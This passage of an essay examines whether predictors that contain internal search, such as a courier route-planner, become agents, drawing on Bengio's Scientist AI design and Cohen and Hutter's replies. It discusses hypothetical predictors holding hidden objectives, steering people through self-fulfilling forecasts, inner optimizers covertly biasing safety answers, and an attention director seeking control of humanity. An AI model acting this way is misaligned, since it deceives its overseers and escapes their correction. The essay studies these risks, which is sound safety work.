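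The Sokoban network has only nine layers per move, but it can continue a plan from one move to the next. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 45 layers of computation, its plans became more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network also learned to get extra time by itself, sometimes walking in circles at the start of a level while its plan improves.

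William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. So unless TC0 equals P, no such transformer can solve every listed Markov decision process in a single pass. A large enough network could still handle every map up to a given size.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a transformer can overcome much of this limit by writing out intermediate steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, a transformer can solve every problem in P. For the courier, a language model could write down each cell's distance from the destination and refer back to those numbers later. A transformer limited to polynomially many steps still could not solve PSPACE-complete planning problems in the worst case, unless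 P equals PSPACE.

Written reasoning also makes a search easier to test for. Suppose a model lists two routes for the courier, writes down their lengths, and forecasts the first step of the shorter one. The written comparison might be a by-product, as Leela's look-ahead sometimes is. A researcher can check by changing one length so that the other route is shorter, then letting the model continue. If the forecast switches to that route, the model is running an embedded search, partly in the text.

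## Whether an embedded search makes the predictor an agent

A predictor that searches for the courier's shortest route is optimizing her journey. If her destination changes, it searches for a route to the new one, and nothing in the program favors one destination over another.

A different predictor might choose its forecasts for their effects. Suppose the courier reads each forecast and, when two routes are equally short, takes the one it names. A predictor could then send her past a particular café by naming the route that passes it, and its forecasts would all come true. The two programs choose a forecast differently:

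```
ascribed objective:  find the shortest route to her destination,
                     then forecast its first step
held objective:      of the forecasts that would come true,
                     give the one most likely to take her past the café
```

An ascribed objective belongs to the predicted agent, and the predictor fills it in separately for each agent. A held objective determines what the predictor itself outputs. A record of accurate forecasts can't distinguish the two, but moving the café to another street could, because it would change some of the second program's forecasts and none of the first's.

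Both predictors run a search, so both contain an internal optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition doesn't distinguish between them either, and the path searcher's program could also steer a delivery robot.

One reader of the 2019 work argued that a model that uses planning machinery to predict others contains an optimizer but isn't one itself. The reply was that a learned model could use the same machinery to make its own plans. Having this machinery makes it easier to give the model an objective of its own, but training would still have to supply that objective and let it control the output.

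### Two senses of modeling a human

A commenter on the same work noted that "human modelling" can mean that a predictor simulates a person's judgment as a source of information about that person. It can also mean that training produces a network that itself reasons like a person, with human-like goals, because this is a good way to match what people do. The commenter was unsure how likely the second outcome is, but thought it more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction.

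If every training trip went to one address, the courier's predictor might learn either a planner that looks up the destination each time or one with that address built in. Both would make the same forecasts in training. The difference may never matter if people use the outputs only as forecasts. But if someone used the outputs of the planner with the built-in address to steer a robot, the robot would go to that address whatever destination its owner gave it.

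Varied data make a built-in goal less likely, because a network that always plans for one address would mispredict everyone going elsewhere. A network that predicts many people has to infer each person's goal from the context. Its planner is then more like the path searcher's, although anyone who controls the context can choose the goal it plans for.

### A predictor designed to have no goals

The Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor that Yoshua Bengio's group is designing, relies on the argument that an ascribed objective is harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, a classifier trained only to give the observed labels high probability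 has no goal, but one that artificially counts one class double has a preference.

The 2026 version of the design has four main parts:

- A preparation step separates facts from claims. If a web page states that a drug works, the training data record that the page made the claim, and the truth of the claim remains an open question.
- The Predictor estimates the probability of one statement given others. Training pushes it toward the Bayesian posterior, which is what the prior and the data together imply.
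- The Explainer proposes statements that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is.
- The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

The preparation step addresses the second sense of human modeling. The Predictor has to explain why an author wrote a text, whereas a network that learns to continue the text has to write as the author would. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor could in principle supply the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model. Such a Predictor could therefore still imitate people if asked.

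The posterior probability of a statement y, given a context x, is an average over possible models W of how the world works:

```
P(y | x, data) = sum over W of P(y | x, W, data) · P(W | x, data)
```

Some of these models may include a burglar planning a break-in. Forecasting his next move may require searching for the best way into the building, but the result of that search only contributes to a probability. Bengio and colleagues argue that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because conditioning on data gives it no objective over its own outputs. A good model of the burglar also raises the estimated risk of burglary, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

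A modeled agent could be an exception if it acts in order to influence the predictor. Paul Christiano described such a case in 2016. One possible explanation of the training data is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting them so that a predictor comes to rely on the broadcasts, which would let the beings later insert a harmful "mistake". The predictor would only be ascribing this objective to the beings, but the objective would still control its forecasts.

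Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation is longer than it needs to be, because the beings have to pick out a world worth influencing, and a model that specifies the same world directly is simpler. Bengio and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that instructions for a hidden agent would make a theory longer, and so less probable under the prior. Both arguments depend on the relative lengths of programs that nobody has written.

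### Training without a reward for consequences

The design also requires that the data stay fixed during a training run and that developers not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

The paper illustrates the formal version with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The released forecast influences which way it moves. Up and down are equivalent in the prior, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number up at 3 must push it down equally hard at −3. A predictor that steers toward 5 breaks this rule because it pushes up at both 3 and −3, but one that steers toward 0 satisfies it. Invariance therefore excludes many arbitrary goals but not all steering, as the paper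 acknowledges. The requirement also applies to the training process, so an imperfectly trained predictor may still break the symmetry.

### The 2026 safety bound

Training could produce a harmful Predictor by accident even without rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem limits the probability of getting one:

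```
P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R
```

Randomly initialized Predictors are grouped into bands with similar training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and training can increase that fraction by at most a factor of C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

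The proof only adds up the bands, so the result depends on whether C and R are really small. The wider safety case rests on these assumptions:

- The same limit C holds in every band and at every step of training, and training never reaches a Predictor that random initialization could not have produced.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band, because serious harm requires many coordinated errors.
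- Training receives no signal about the effects of released answers.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer events.
- The exact posterior, used with the guardrail, would be safe over the whole deployment. Many answers that each add an acceptable risk could otherwise add up to an unacceptable one.

The theorem itself needs only the first assumption. It doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents that people build around the Predictor. It also measures harm by the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal.

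### An optimizer hidden in the weights

Bengio and colleagues concede that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. Their remaining concern is that an inner optimizer in the weights could give mostly coherent explanations while steering answers about safety. They reply that such an optimizer would either show signs of agency in those explanations or have to make many coordinated errors, which are rare under the bound.

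In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to miss 100 dangerous turns for each of 100 users. If a Predictor had a 1 percent chance of making each error and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

An embedded search makes it especially doubtful that the errors are independent, because one planner with a held objective could produce all 10,000. If the network already had a planner for forecasting people, producing those errors would require only a goal for the planner and a connection from its plan to the output. Specifying a destination for the courier's planner took 8.6 bits. A harmful goal in a real network would take more bits, but it would not require 10,000 separate coincidences.

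The errors might barely affect the training loss either. Suppose questions about safety get 1 percent of the weight in training, and the Predictor answers one in a million of them harmfully, with each harmful answer adding 10 bits of loss. The average loss rises by a ten-millionth of a bit. The argument then depends on whether training favors such networks over harmless ones with the same loss. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on the loss.

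Neither C nor R is directly computable in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

Cohen and Hutter give a separate reason to doubt that a hidden objective would survive training. They consider a subagent inside an imitator that lets accurate imitations through during training and waits for a chance to act later. Until then it only approves the output, a task so trivial that, they argue, training should replace the subagent with something more useful or with a constant. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

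The argument is weaker against the planner itself. A predictor that plans on behalf of other people uses its planner throughout training, so training would keep it. Only the hidden goal and the part that decides when to pursue it would go unused.

### A search for accurate forecasts

Some searches inside a predictor do have a held objective. Jessica Taylor's weather forecaster, which decides which clouds to simulate in detail, chooses its computations to make the forecast accurate. Cohen and Hutter trace an argument about this kind of search to an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, and call it the Attention Director Argument:

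1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
3. Those decisions need a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and all available resources.
5. The part that directs attention will recognize this and seek control.

Cohen and Hutter first object that step 4 is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas a forecast is finished quickly. Their main objection concerns what the attention director would believe about its own choices. A simple model of those choices covers only their effects inside the computation, while a longer one also includes their effects on the rest of the world. The choices have no visible effect outside until the computation ends, so until then the simple model explains everything the attention director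 has experienced.

One answer is that a predictor of people already needs a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model describes only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the attention director also needs predictions of what would follow from the actions it doesn't take. Those predictions require extra rules linking each possible choice to the state of one particular computer.

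Unusual computations might still affect the outside world through hardware faults. But engineers work hard to prevent this, and the attention director would have no reason to look for such an effect until one had happened by accident. This is a good reply for a predictor that makes each forecast in a sealed computation. It shows only that this objective would probably stay confined to the computation, not that a held objective is harmless in general.

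### Computing a plan without carrying it out

The Rational Subroutine Argument, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, applies directly to ascribed objectives. According to the argument, a system that can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends must contain a subroutine that can do such reasoning. The conclusion is that this subroutine will probably find that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its own ends, and will therefore do it.

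Cohen and Hutter accept that the ability would exist, but reply that a planning subroutine takes a goal, a set of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. It might work out which keystrokes would send the emails and bank payments needed to manufacture computers, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments.

Finishing the plan would also carry it out if the available actions were to write particular values into the same computer memory that stores the subroutine's output. But predicting a person never requires giving the subroutine such actions as inputs, because the person can't act by writing to the predictor's memory.

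This reply shows why an embedded search need not act on its own results, but it does not settle what happens when the predictor outputs the plan and someone follows it.

### When an embedded search would matter

The way developers score forecasts can turn an ascribed objective into one the predictor holds. Suppose the courier has two equally short routes. If the forecast gives each route 50 percent, she picks at random, and if it gives north 90 percent, she goes north 90 percent of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but under the logarithmic score the first has an average penalty of 1 bit and the second about 0.47 bits. Training on the outcomes of released forecasts would therefore reward the predictor for making her more predictable.

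The Scientist AI avoids this by predicting what would happen if it gave a particular answer, without being trained on the effects of its released answers. If several answers would each come true once released, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), an overview from Bengio's organization LawZero, acknowledges that making such hypothetical predictions accurate remains an open problem. Developers would also have to stop choosing between versions of the system by how well their released forecasts turned out, a rule they could easily break by accident.

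The search also matters more if it can affect the world before the forecast is finished. A predictor that runs web searches, sends messages or executes code has observed its choices changing things outside its own computation, so Cohen and Hutter's simple model would no longer explain its observations. Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool only if it reduces the error on the current question and training doesn't teach the Predictor to steer the world through it. They leave the design of a full agent with tools to later work.

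Even a sealed predictor can cause harm if people release its plans. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of a predictor that is asked how to cure cancer and might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. Bengio and colleagues had written in 2025 that requests for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, such as seeking power, even without a reward. They also noted that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

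Another critic objected that the line between predictor and agent depends on how people use the output. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the move it rates highest, though nothing inside it has changed. The objection is right about the whole system, but it still matters where the goal comes from. A user who builds an agent from the path searcher supplies the destination and can change it. If the predictor holds an objective of its own, the user may not know it exists.

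Demand for agents makes this kind of use likely. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people want agents with goals and are building them. One of his group's responses is to use the goal-free Predictor as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, so a guardrail for a strong planner may need to do a good deal of planning itself.

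Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that members of the public should not be able to ask how agents would behave. This would prevent someone from getting a recipe for a drug by asking what an expert chemist would do, or from asking where the courier will go next.
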